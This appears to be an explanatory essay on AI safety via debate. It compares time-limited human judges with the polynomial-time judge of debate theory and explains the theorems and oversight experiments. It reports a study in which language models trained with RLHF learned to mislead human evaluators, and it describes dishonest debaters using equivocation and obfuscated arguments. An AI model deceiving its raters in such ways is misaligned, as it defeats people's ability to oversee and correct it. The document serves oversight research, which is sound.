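# Time-limited human judges and the polynomial-time judge of AI debate theory

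## What AI debate is, and why experimenters cap a judge's time

AI safety via debate is a proposed method of supervising AI systems that can work out more than their supervisors can. Two AI systems argue for competing answers to a question, and a judge, who may be much weaker than either, picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) set out the method in *AI safety via debate* and proved a theorem about an idealised version of it. Loosely, they showed that if both debaters argue as well as possible, a judge capable of only a modest amount of computation (technically, polynomial time) can settle questions far harder than any it could answer alone.

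Four years later Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, gave human judges 90 seconds with a story of about 5,000 words and an argument for each of two answers. Such a person may be a real-world version of the limited judge in debate theory, or the two may have little in common except that each has a limited resource. If they are a good match, experiments with hurried judges bear on whether the theory describes anything people could build. Otherwise, researchers may be learning about little more than hurried reading.

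### The supervision problem

Developers shape the behaviour of AI systems largely through human judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a system's outputs. Developers train a model to predict those ratings, then train the system to produce outputs that the model rates highly. This assumes that the raters can tell good work from bad.

Irving and colleagues described how the assumption fails in stages as tasks get harder. A person can do some tasks, such as labelling a picture, and an AI system can learn these by imitation. There are other tasks a person cannot do but can recognise when done well, such as making a robot perform a backflip. For harder tasks still, a person cannot tell whether the result is good, because the behaviour is too hard to follow or the flaw in an answer is too subtle. One could train a second system to point out flaws, but a claimed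 flaw may itself be mistaken, and the mistake may be just as hard to see. Debate continues this process with objections, and objections to those objections, until a person can decide.

The general problem is now called scalable oversight, which Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) define in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* as the supervision of AI systems more intelligent than humans. Researchers have already measured a milder form of it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to evaluate a language model's answers before and after RLHF. Approval rose after RLHF, but correctness barely changed. On programming tasks, the evaluators' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. They had ten minutes for each program both before and after the training, so haste alone cannot explain the rise.

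### The rules of the game

In its simplest form the debate of Irving and colleagues runs as follows.

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides which debater won.
5. The game is zero-sum: one debater's win is the other's loss, and each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

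Irving and colleagues also suggest instructing the judge that the winner is whoever "said the most useful true thing". Developers would train the debaters by having them play this game repeatedly, much as they train systems to play Go. After training, the system can state its answer at step 2 and stop there. The hope that this will work rests on their claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Whether that is true in any particular setting is, in their view, an empirical question.

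The running example is a question about where to go on vacation. Alice, the first debater, proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice then points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, which makes the judge favor Alaska until Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no further statement that would change the judge's mind, she resigns and Bali wins.

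The debate ends when a debater sees nothing left to add that would help, even if the judge felt ready to decide earlier. The judge might have felt sure after Bob's opening because they had not thought about passports, and again after Alice's objection because they did not know about the expedited service. Alice also cannot switch to Hawaii halfway through, because Bali was a sufficient reply to Alaska and a debater who abandons an answer loses.

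All the possible points and replies about Alaska and Bali form a huge branching tree, and the debate follows a single path through it. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), which retells the example, explains why one path can be enough. A debater who is good at predicting which lines of argument will win picks the strongest one available. If even that line fails, the judge has reason to think the others would have failed too. This inference requires optimal play, meaning that both debaters make the best possible move at every turn, given that particular judge. If Bob had not thought of the expedited service, the judge would have sent the traveller to Alaska, and the transcript would not have revealed the error.

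### Polynomial time, P, NP and PSPACE

Complexity theory is the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. It studies how that time and memory grow with the input length, usually written *n*, which is the number of symbols it takes to write the problem down. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. It runs in exponential time if the number of steps grows exponentially with *n*, as 2ⁿ does.

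| Input length *n* | *n*² steps | *n*³ steps | 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 400 | 8,000 | about 1 million |
| 50 | 2,500 | 125,000 | about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

On a machine that performs a billion steps a second, the *n*³ algorithm finishes an input of length 100 in a thousandth of a second. The 2ⁿ algorithm needs about 13 days at length 50 and some 40 trillion years at length 100. However, polynomial time describes how the number of steps grows with input length and doesn't set a limit in seconds. An algorithm that takes *n*¹⁰⁰ steps is also polynomial, even though it is too slow to be practical.

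The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that some algorithm can answer in polynomial time. NP contains those where a "yes" comes with evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time, however hard the evidence was to find. Suppose a conference has 100 talks and ten time slots, and some pairs of talks cannot share a slot because they have the same speaker. Checking a finished timetable requires looking at no more than 4,950 pairs. But there are 10¹⁰⁰ ways to assign the talks, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm that can find a working timetable in every case of this kind.

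PSPACE contains the questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting the prime numbers among all numbers of up to *n* binary digits. A computer can go through the numbers one at a time, test each, and keep a running tally. For *n* = 100, the tally fits in 100 binary digits, but the loop runs 2¹⁰⁰ times. Every problem in NP is also in PSPACE, because a computer can try each possible piece of evidence in turn and erase it before trying the next.

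These classes correspond to stages of the supervision problem. P corresponds to tasks a person can do, and NP to tasks a person can only check. Debate corresponds to PSPACE because, by the 2018 theorem, a polynomial-time judge can decide any question in that class when both sides play optimally.

Irving and colleagues called their complexity arguments "analogies only" because they did not expect any practical learning algorithm for the debaters to reach all of PSPACE. Debate is meant for "fuzzy humans", but they modelled the human judge as an arbitrary polynomial-time algorithm to gain intuition about the method. They did not argue that a human is such an algorithm, and they left it to experiments to find out whether people judge well enough.

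A time limit on a human judge is an imperfect substitute for the polynomial-time limit in debate theory. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) models a person with limited effort who checks the claims of a single AI system, with no opposing debater. It notes that a check that takes an algorithm little computation can still be hard for a person. Both can easily compare two entries in a timetable, but reading a long proof in one pass may be beyond a person's attention or knowledge, even when a program could do it instantly.

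### Why experiments need an artificial gap

To test debate, an experimenter needs debaters with an advantage over the judge. In 2018 that was hard to arrange directly, because AI systems were worse than people at most things worth debating. Irving and colleagues proposed instead to show the debaters something the judge cannot see, which in their words replaces "thinks better" with "knows more".

AI progress has weakened that reason. Carro and colleagues used a strong model, Claude Opus 4.5, for both debaters, and they recruited judges with no expertise in the scientific topics under debate. The debaters had no privileged access to the answers. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it.

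A second difficulty remains even as AI systems improve. People would most want to use debate on questions with no other source of truth, but without one an experimenter cannot tell whether the debate reached the right answer. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* recommends starting with questions whose answers the experimenters know but the judge does not. The false answer must also be plausible, or the honest debater wins merely because the alternative is easy to reject. The experimenter therefore needs a judge who lacks the knowledge or capacity to settle the question alone, and someone outside the debate who can check the result.

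Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) built their experiments around this requirement in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, using a design called sandwiching that Ajeya Cotra had proposed the year before. The experimenter picks a task on which an AI system does better than ordinary participants but worse than experts. The participants then try to get reliable answers from the system without help from the experts, who only mark the results at the end.

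Experimenters can also make such a sandwich by varying time instead of expertise, which is in several respects more convenient. *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) introduced a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts that many later studies of oversight have used. Each question went to five people who had 40 seconds to search the text and 5 more to choose an answer. On half of the questions in the final set, most of these hurried readers were wrong. Other people read the same texts with no time limit, and the majority answer among three of them was correct 93.5% of the time. No one in either group needed a degree, so the experimenter gets a reliable answer key from readers who differ from the ones who fail mostly in how much time they had.

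Capping a judge's time is also cheap. Pang and colleagues paid their timed readers $2.25, plus small bonuses, for ten questions, whereas suitable domain experts may be difficult or expensive to find, according to the 2019 article. The experimenter can adjust the gap by changing the time limit, without recruiting anyone new.

Bowman and colleagues show how well a time limit can work. They allowed 5 minutes for QuALITY questions about stories that would ordinarily take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants working alone got 48.6% right, compared with 25% for guessing among the four options. The AI model alone got between 59% and 67%, depending on how the experimenters prompted it. The published figure for readers without a time limit is 93.5%. The model therefore scored between the two groups of people, as sandwiching requires. The 48.6% figure excludes one participant, apparently a gifted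 speed-reader, who scored 89% alone in the same 5 minutes, so the limit created no useful gap for that person.

Other studies have set their own limits. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) allowed 5 minutes per judgement. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gave people 45 seconds to check an AI system's solution to a school mathematics problem. Wen and colleagues allowed 3 minutes for reading comprehension questions. Of all these studies, only the two by Parrish and colleagues showed the judge arguments for opposing answers.

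Time is also scarce in real supervision. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count human time among the most expensive resources in oversight. Wen and colleagues note that the ratings developers collect typically come from people in a hurry. An experimenter might cap a judge's time to imitate a busy rater, or to imitate a judge who is less capable than the debaters. The time limit could be the same in both cases, but the second use depends on a much stronger assumption, that a lack of time can stand in for a lack of ability.

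Experimenters give practical reasons for their caps. In the 90-second study, the cap was meant to stop judges from reading the story and finding the answer themselves. Bowman and colleagues likewise wanted to prevent a full reading, so that participants would have to rely on the model. Neither group mentions polynomial time in explaining its cap, so treating the cap as a stand-in for the theorem's bound on the judge means supplying an argument that these researchers did not make.

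The original proposal gives the reconstruction some support. Irving and colleagues suggested debates between humans "in domains where experts have much more time than the judge", and listed access to more information and greater expertise as alternatives. They made the suggestion well after the theorem, while discussing whether human judgement is sophisticated enough for honesty to be the winning strategy, and they did not connect it to any bound on computation. They had relative time in mind, meaning how much more of it the experts have than the judge. The 90-second study fits this closely, since the people who wrote its arguments had read the whole story first.

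## The polynomial-time judge: what the theorem assumes and proves

Whether a hurried reader resembles the judge in debate theory depends on what the 2018 theorem assumes about the judge and the debaters. Irving and colleagues arrived at the theorem by starting with a judge who works alone, then adding the debaters' statements one at a time.

### From a lone judge to a long debate

The theorem replaces the human judge with an algorithm, H. It reads a yes-or-no question *q* and the debaters' statements about it, then outputs 1 for yes or 0 for no. Its running time is polynomial in the length of *q*, so it has time to read only statements of polynomial length. For simplicity, Alice always argues for yes and Bob for no.

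If nobody speaks, H has to answer by itself. The questions it can settle are then simply those in P.

Now suppose Alice makes one statement, *x*, before H decides. She can win if there is some *x* for which H outputs 1, written ∃*x* H(*q*, *x*), where ∃ means "there is". For the conference timetable, *x* is a finished timetable and H checks the pairs of talks. If no working timetable exists, nothing Alice says will pass the check, so the judge does not need to trust her. NP is the class of questions that one statement can settle in this way.

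For some questions, Alice has no evidence that the judge could check alone. One example is whether a smaller circuit could do exactly the same job as a given electronic circuit with 100 on-off inputs. Alice can draw a smaller circuit, but it might differ from the original on just one of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible input settings, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method that can rule this out in every case.

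Bob solves the judge's problem by naming a setting *y* on which the two circuits give different outputs, if Alice's circuit is not a true replacement. The judge then runs both circuits on that one setting. If her circuit is a true replacement, no such setting exists and Bob loses. The answer to the question is therefore yes exactly when ∃*x* ∀*y* H(*q*, *x*, *y*), where ∀ means "for every". That is, Alice can draw a circuit such that the judge sides with her whatever setting Bob names. Questions of this form make up the class Σ₂P, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of classes with P at the bottom and NP at the first level.

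Each further statement adds another quantifier (∃ or ∀) and moves the debate up one level of the polynomial hierarchy. Irving and colleagues also matched the levels with ways of training AI systems, starting with supervised learning, in which a system imitates answers that the judge could have given.

| Statements before the judge decides | "Yes" means | Class | Comparable training method |
|---|---|---|---|
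| None | H(*q*) | P | Supervised learning |
| One, by Alice | ∃*x* H(*q*, *x*) | NP | Reinforcement learning |
| Two, by Alice then Bob | ∃*x* ∀*y* H(*q*, *x*, *y*) | Σ₂P | Two-round games |
| A fixed number, *k* | ∃ and ∀ alternate *k* times | ΣₖP | *k*-round games |
| A number that grows polynomially with the length of *q* | ∃ and ∀ alternate that many times | PSPACE | Games with a variable number of rounds |

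The fourth row covers debates with any fixed limit on the number of statements, even a thousand, as long as the limit is the same for questions of every length. Debate can reach PSPACE only if the limit rises as the questions get longer.

### The theorem and its proof

The theorem concerns the last row. For any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge with which the debater defending the correct answer wins a debate of polynomially many steps, provided both debaters play optimally. A "problem" is a family of questions of every length, such as "Are there exactly *k* primes below 2ⁿ?"

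The proof takes Irving and colleagues two sentences. A textbook result says that for any problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time algorithm H, and a polynomial number of turns, such that the answer to *q* is yes exactly when

∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … H(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) = 1.

If Alice chooses the statements marked ∃, Bob chooses those marked ∀, and H is the judge, the debate gives the right answer.

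We can see why by working backward from the end of the debate. If Bob has the last turn, he wins whenever some closing statement makes H output 0. On the turn before, Alice therefore looks for a statement after which Bob has no such closing. One turn earlier, Bob looks for a statement that leaves Alice without one of those, and so on back to the beginning. Alice has a winning opening if the formula is true, and Bob has a winning reply to every opening if it is false.

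Whoever speaks later has the advantage of knowing what the other has said. Suppose each side picks 0 or 1, and Alice wins if the two picks match. She loses if she goes first, because Bob can pick the other digit, but wins if she goes second, because she can copy his. This is why the order of ∃ and ∀ matters, and why each extra turn can let a debate settle more questions.

Board games have the same structure. A player has a forced win if there is a move such that, for every reply, there is a further move, and so on until the player wins. Irving and colleagues note that perfect play in Go with a limited number of turns is a problem in PSPACE. Two debaters can play the game to settle whether the first player has a forced win, and the judge only has to know the rules and count the score.

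Most of the mathematics is in the textbook result, which goes back to the 1981 paper *Alternation* by Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer. They studied alternating machines, which are hypothetical computers whose computation can branch. At some steps, such a machine accepts if at least one branch accepts, and at others only if all branches do. They proved that alternating machines running in polynomial time solve exactly the problems in PSPACE. Their paper has no debaters or judge, although they saw that these machines would help in analysing two-player games.

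It is surprising that a short debate can settle the outcome of a very long computation. The proof works as follows.

1. Call everything in a computer's memory at one moment, together with its place in the program, a snapshot. If a snapshot fits in 100 binary digits, there are at most 2¹⁰⁰ different snapshots. A computation that runs for longer than that must repeat one, and will then go round in circles forever. So if the computer ever answers yes, it does so within 2¹⁰⁰ steps.
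2. Alice claims that the computer gets from its starting snapshot to a "yes" snapshot within that many steps.
3. She states what the snapshot is halfway through. Bob chooses which half of the computation to dispute.
4. They repeat this with the disputed half. After 100 halvings, Alice's claim is about a single step, and the judge checks it against the computer's rules.

If Alice's first claim is false, at least one of the two halves is false, whatever midpoint she gives. Bob can keep choosing a false half until the judge sees a step that breaks the rules. Each snapshot is as long as the memory, and the number of halvings is also proportional to the memory. Chandra and colleagues therefore found that a machine with *S* cells of memory needs an alternating computation of about *S*² steps.

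According to Irving and colleagues, ordinary arguments allow the same rearrangement. A debater can state what the first half of a long chain of reasoning establishes, and the debate can then continue with whichever half is in doubt, even though the chain may seem to require going through it from start to finish.

Debates under these rules cannot solve problems outside PSPACE, because a computer with polynomial memory could work out the result of optimal play by going through the tree of possible debates one branch at a time.

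The 2018 theorem also depends on the judge being short of time, because a shortage of memory has quite different consequences. Chandra and colleagues showed that an alternating machine with memory proportional to the logarithm of the input length solves exactly the problems in P. In a debate, this corresponds to a judge who hears each statement once and can keep only very brief notes. Even with perfect debaters, such a judge could settle only what a polynomial-time algorithm could settle alone.

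### Counting primes by halves

Irving and colleagues illustrate the method with prime numbers. There are six primes below 16: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose Alice claims there are seven. She must split the range in half and give a count for each half, and the judge checks that the two counts add up to seven. Bob then picks the half he disputes.

| Range | Alice's claim | True count | Alice's split | Bob disputes |
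|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 7 | 6 | 4 up to 7, then 3 | 8 to 15 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 2 | 1 up to 11, then 2 | 12 to 15 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 | 1 up to 13, then 1 | 14 to 15 |
| 14 to 15 | 1 | 0 | 0 for 14, 1 for 15 | 15 |

After four halvings, Alice is committed to the claim that 15 is prime. The judge finds that 15 is 3 × 5 and declares Bob the winner.

Hiding the extra prime somewhere else would not have helped Alice. Two true counts cannot add up to a false total, so at least one of her halves would still have been wrong at every stage. Her optimal play was to say six at the start, because she could then have given true counts at every stage, and the final test would have supported her whichever number Bob steered towards.

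A judge could count the primes below 16 without help. There are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ numbers below 2¹⁰⁰, but halving that range a hundred times leaves only one. The judge does a hundred additions and tests whether that number is prime, which an algorithm can do in polynomial time. For primes below 2²⁰⁰, the judge needs two hundred halvings.

The debaters' work grows much faster than the judge's. The best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite, from 1987, takes roughly 2^(*n*/2) steps to count the primes below 2ⁿ. At a billion steps a second, a count takes about 13 days for *n* = 100 and 40 trillion years for *n* = 200, and Alice needs a new count at each halving. Going from 100 to 200 only doubles the number of halvings the judge has to follow, but it makes the counts infeasible for any real debater.

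The judge also depends heavily on Bob. If Bob disputes the wrong half even once, Alice can give true counts from then on and win with a false total. If she confines the error to one half each time and Bob finds that half with 99% reliability, he catches the lie in 96% of debates with four halvings, but only 37% of those with a hundred.

The same technique can settle what state a simulated process, such as a physical system, will be in after exponentially many steps. Irving and colleagues point out that this version requires a deterministic process, in which each state fixes the next. If the process is random, Alice and Bob have no single history to divide in half.

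### One debater and a judge who uses chance

A judge can also settle any problem in PSPACE without an opponent for Alice. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) cites Shamir's 1992 theorem that IP = PSPACE. IP, for "interactive proof", is the class of problems that a polynomial-time judge can settle by questioning a single untrusted prover with unlimited computing power.

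This judge has to choose some questions at random. If the questions followed a fixed rule, the prover could predict them all and write out the whole conversation in advance. The judge would then only be checking a written document in polynomial time, as in NP.

Random questions are not enough by themselves. Suppose Bob leaves the prime-counting debate and the judge tosses a coin to decide which half to examine. If Alice puts her error in one half each time, the judge has to guess right four times in a row to catch her, which happens with probability 1/16. For primes below 2¹⁰⁰, the probability is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. Shamir's proof solves this problem by using algebra to turn the question into a claim about polynomials. Two different polynomials agree at only a few points, so a lie about one of them shows up at almost any point the judge picks at random. The judge can reduce the small remaining chance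 of error by repeating the test.

Shamir's judge uses algebra and randomness to catch a lie. In a debate, the judge relies instead on Bob, who knows where the lie is and leads the judge to it. Under optimal play, the judge needs no randomness and never gets the answer wrong. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Feige and Kilian combined the two methods in 1997, using two competing provers and algebraic techniques, and needed fewer rounds than a standard interactive proof.

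Bob has a further advantage over algebra for supervising AI, because the algebraic method requires an exact mathematical description of the computation, and nobody can write one down for human judgement. At best, developers can ask a person a question and see the answer. Complexity theorists call something that can only be consulted this way a black box or oracle. Brown-Cohen and colleagues stress that IP = PSPACE is false in general once computations can consult a black box. It can fail quite badly. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported in *Open No More* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that researchers have constructed an oracle that puts some problems a quantum computer could solve efficiently outside IP.

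The halving argument still works with a black box because each step of the computation is something the judge can check. If the disputed step is a question to a person, the judge can ask it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues developed debates for this setting and count how often the judge consults human judgement as well as how long the judge runs. So there is a mathematical reason for having two debaters when the judge is human, which doesn't depend on whether people enjoy or are used to hearing both sides.

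### The six premises

The theorem holds under the following conditions.

1. **The judge is a fixed algorithm that makes no errors.** The theorem allows the designer to choose a judge to suit the problem. The prime-counting judge, for instance, comes with rules for addition and a test for primes. An experimenter who recruits a human judge has to take the person's abilities as they are, including a tendency to make mistakes.
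2. **The judge's running time grows polynomially with the length of the question.** This restricts how quickly the time may increase as questions get longer, but sets no limit in seconds.
3. **The number of turns may grow polynomially too.** Counting primes takes 100 halvings below 2¹⁰⁰ and 200 below 2²⁰⁰. With a fixed number of turns, the theorem's argument reaches only a fixed level of the polynomial hierarchy.
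4. **The debaters have unlimited computation.** Irving and colleagues wanted the judge's supervision to be the only limit on the system. Brown-Cohen and colleagues object that an honest debater may then have to simulate exponentially many steps, which no actual AI system can do. They add that if both debaters are limited, the dishonest one might have an advantage.
5. **Both debaters play optimally.** Bob must never pick the wrong half, and Alice must never defend a true count badly.
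6. **The judge can check the last step.** In the examples this means testing one number for primality, comparing two snapshots or counting the score in Go. If the last step is too hard for the judge, the halvings have only made the question smaller, without settling it.

Only the second premise limits the judge's time, and it is also partly a guarantee of time. Under the theorem, polynomial time is enough for a judge with optimal debaters, so the judge must have as much time as H needs. Even optimal debaters cannot make up for a check that the judge has no time to carry out. If the judge of the first prime-counting debate had to stop just before testing 15, all of Alice's sums would have added up so far, and the judge would have no grounds for rejecting her claim that there are seven primes.

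The first premise is also easy to overlook, because the theorem is often summarized as a result about what "a polynomial-time judge" can do. The theorem proves that a suitable judge exists for each problem. It does not cover an algorithm with just as much time that applies the wrong rule at the end or is swayed by the wording of the statements. We therefore cannot tell from a judge's running time whether debate will work with that judge.

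### Whether debate adds any power

Under the theorem, debate extends what a polynomial-time judge can solve only if PSPACE contains problems that no such judge could solve alone, which nobody has proved. If P equaled PSPACE, every problem the theorem covers would have a polynomial-time algorithm, and the judge could run it without the debaters.

If P = NP, the whole polynomial hierarchy would collapse to P, so debates with a fixed number of turns would not let the judge settle any problems it couldn't settle alone. Debates whose length grows with the size of the question might still do so, because PSPACE could still be larger than P.

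Most complexity theorists believe that P and PSPACE differ, but progress towards a proof has been slow. *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* (Williams, 2025) showed that some problems solvable with memory proportional to the input length *n* require nearly *n*² steps on a standard model of a computer. This was the first lower bound of its type appreciably above *n* on such a general model. Proving that P ≠ PSPACE requires a much stronger bound: a problem of this kind that takes more than *n*ᵏ steps for every fixed power *k*.

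In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture about the difficulty of problems in NP. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula of a certain simple form can be made true. It held that any algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps, where *n* is the number of variables and *c* is some constant above zero. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the new algorithm needs fewer steps, with an exponent of about *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*). The algorithm still takes far more than polynomial time, and it does not speed up every problem in NP.

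The refutation of ETH doesn't affect the debate theorem, whose proof never used that hypothesis, and P versus NP and P versus PSPACE both remain open. It does change the estimate of how much a judge working alone would struggle with very large cases of 3-SAT. However, Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on any input that would fit in a computer.

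Experts' confidence that P ≠ NP has barely moved. Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put the probability at 97% before the refutation and 95% after it. He raised it to 96% in November, when Anthropic and OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Because NP lies inside PSPACE, P ≠ NP would imply P ≠ PSPACE, so anyone who accepts Aaronson's figure should be at least 96% confident that debate adds power in the theorem's sense.

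That sense of "power" can differ from the practical one. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow observes that P might equal NP through an algorithm too slow for anyone to use. P might also differ from NP while existing programs handle the cases people care about well. The same holds for P and PSPACE, so a judge might need debaters in practice even if the two classes were equal, or might not need them for any question of realistic length even if the classes differ.

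## Counting the judge's consultations instead of running time

The 2018 theorem allows the judge any amount of time that grows polynomially with the length of the input. That limit is too loose for anyone who has to pay human judges. A judge who spent *n*² seconds on a text of *n* words would satisfy it, but would need more than nine months for a 5,000-word story. In slides on their 2023 paper about doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues named the expense of human judgement as a challenge for the earlier theory and called for tight bounds on the number of human consultations a debate requires.

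Irving and colleagues considered how many statements a judge can follow at once. Theorists later counted requests for human judgement and the bits of a debate that the judge reads. In a person, these measures correspond to the length of argument held in mind, the number of judgements and the amount of text read. Experimenters who set a time limit restrict total minutes, which is a different measure from all three.

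### Human judgement as an oracle

In the 2018 model, the judge is a single algorithm and every step it takes counts as work. The 2023 model of Brown-Cohen and colleagues splits the judge into a simple algorithm that runs the debate and a human who answers the algorithm's yes-or-no questions. The human is the oracle, in the sense of the previous section, so each question counts as one query, answered in one step, even if the person needs an hour to think.

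Three numbers then describe a debate: the honest debater's running time, the judge's running time, and the number of queries to the oracle. The 2018 theorem limits only the judge's running time, while doubly-efficient debate limits all three. The honest debater must finish in polynomial time, and the judge may take time at most proportional to the length of the input and of a single query. The number of queries must grow more slowly than the input and ideally stay constant.

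The debaters also need to know what a person would say, but they use predictions learned in training. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a companion post to the 2023 paper, explains that only the judge's own queries count towards the human effort required.

The main protocol has three steps.

1. Alice writes out the whole computation that leads to her answer. Wherever it calls for human judgement, she writes down the answer she predicts a person would give.
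2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge reads that step and the earlier entries it depends on. If the step follows a fixed rule, the judge applies the rule. If it depends on human judgement, the judge asks a person. Alice wins if the step is correct.

If Alice's answer is false, her record must contain a wrong step, and Bob can find it by doing the computation himself. If her answer is true and she has recorded the work correctly, Bob has no error to point to. Either way, the debate requires at most one human judgement, however long the computation is.

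This is a form of cross-examination, which researchers at OpenAI had introduced a few years earlier for a more practical purpose. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates between people about physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when an ice cube with a large air bubble melts. A dishonest debater could say that "the iceberg" displaces more water once the air escapes, using the term for the ice and air together at one point in the argument and for the ice alone at another. Explaining the trick to the judge took too many words. The new rules let the honest debater question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate, which did not know what had been argued since. After the copy defined "the iceberg", the honest debater could attack whichever step that definition made false.

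Debaters who might be cross-examined on any part of their argument have to settle all of it in advance, much as if they had written it out. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so it takes none of the judge's time. The judge sees only the exchanges that a debater chooses to quote, with the question and answer each limited to 200 characters. According to Barnes and colleagues, cross-examination also raises the theoretical power of debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose evidence is exponentially long.

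### Checking one study out of hundreds

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate their protocol with a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The researcher plans a meta-analysis, which pools the results of existing studies:

1. Search the literature for studies of caffeine and learning in college students.
2. Leave out any study with clear methodological flaws, and keep only randomised trials that measured final exam performance after at least six weeks.
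3. Combine the results using a standard statistical model.
4. Look for reasons why the studies' results differ.

The statistics follow fixed rules, but people have to judge whether a flaw is "clear", so each such judgment is a query to the oracle.

Suppose the search finds 400 studies and an expert needs half an hour to assess each one, or 200 hours in total. In the debate, Alice carries out the plan and records every decision with the passages that support it. Bob goes through her record and objects to the exclusion of one study. The expert reads that study and says whether it has the flaw. The expert now makes one judgement instead of 400, and would make only one even if the search had found 4,000 studies. That judgement still takes half an hour.

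Experts may disagree about a flaw, so the 2023 paper has a second version of the protocol for an oracle whose answers vary. Alice states a probability, for example that three quarters of raters would find a clear flaw in the study. The debaters then use that probability to decide at random whether the analysis treats the study as flawed. Each picks a random number and they combine the two, so neither can rig the result alone. This also deals with a problem Irving and colleagues had with random processes, where a dishonest debater could choose a series of individually plausible accidents. If Bob disputes Alice's figure, the debate stops at that step and the judge asks a number of raters. Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to three quarters. If Bob never objects, the judge accepts the result of the analysis.

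In this version, the number of queries to human raters depends on how sensitive the final answer is to their opinions. If shifting every rater probability by one percentage point changes the chance of a final "yes" by at most *K* points, the number of queries is proportional to *K*² and does not depend on the length of the analysis. The honest debater wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate and taking the majority result makes that more reliable.

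A constant number of queries can still be very large. For *K* = 1, the sampling rule in the published protocol requires about 20 million ratings of the disputed step. A computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants. The theorem is about how the number of queries grows, so an experimenter can't use it alone to work out how many people to hire.

The number of judgements can also stay the same while the amount of reading changes a great deal. The halving method from the prime-counting example also works with an oracle and ends with at most one human query, but the judge has to check a full snapshot of the computer's memory at every halving. If the computation has about a million steps and each snapshot takes up 10,000 symbols, the judge reads 20 snapshots, or 200,000 symbols. With cross-examination, the judge reads only the disputed step and the entries it depends on.

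### The honest debater's work

In the 2023 protocol, the honest debater needs time proportional to at most *T* log *T* for a computation of *T* steps, whereas the 2018 theorem assumes unlimited debaters. Alice has to do the computation once, and Bob has to repeat it and compare. The log *T* factor, which is about 20 for a million steps (using base 2), comes mostly from keeping track of positions in the record. The guarantee holds even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power, because no amount of computation can make a wrong step follow from the entries before it.

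Brown-Cohen and colleagues accepted a narrower theorem in exchange. Their protocol covers only problems that a person could in principle check by reading the entire record, which Alice must be able to write out. PSPACE also includes computations with exponentially many steps, which nobody could write out. They also assume that the debaters predict human judgements very accurately.

The record can be too long to write even when the AI system can solve the problem easily. The companion post considers a system that has learned efficient shortcuts people cannot follow. If a million steps of such reasoning become a million squared when written out for human readers, the record has a trillion steps. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) compare requiring such a record to asking a programmer for documentation so complete that it answers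 every plausible criticism of the code in advance.

In their alternative, Alice breaks a problem into smaller claims and Bob states how probable he thinks each one is. Alice picks a claim whose probability she thinks is wrong, and they break that claim down in the same way until they reach one small enough for a person to judge. For a large software change, the last question might be which version of a library the company is running, which the judge can look up without understanding the rest of the code. The protocol uses human judgement only in the final round, and the debaters never have to write the full argument. It requires arguments that still hold when the probabilities of their parts change slightly. The design is meant to handle obfuscated arguments, which contain an error that neither debater can locate.

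Both protocols therefore economise on the number of human judgements, and neither has anything to say about how long one of those judgements takes.

### Counting the bits a judge reads

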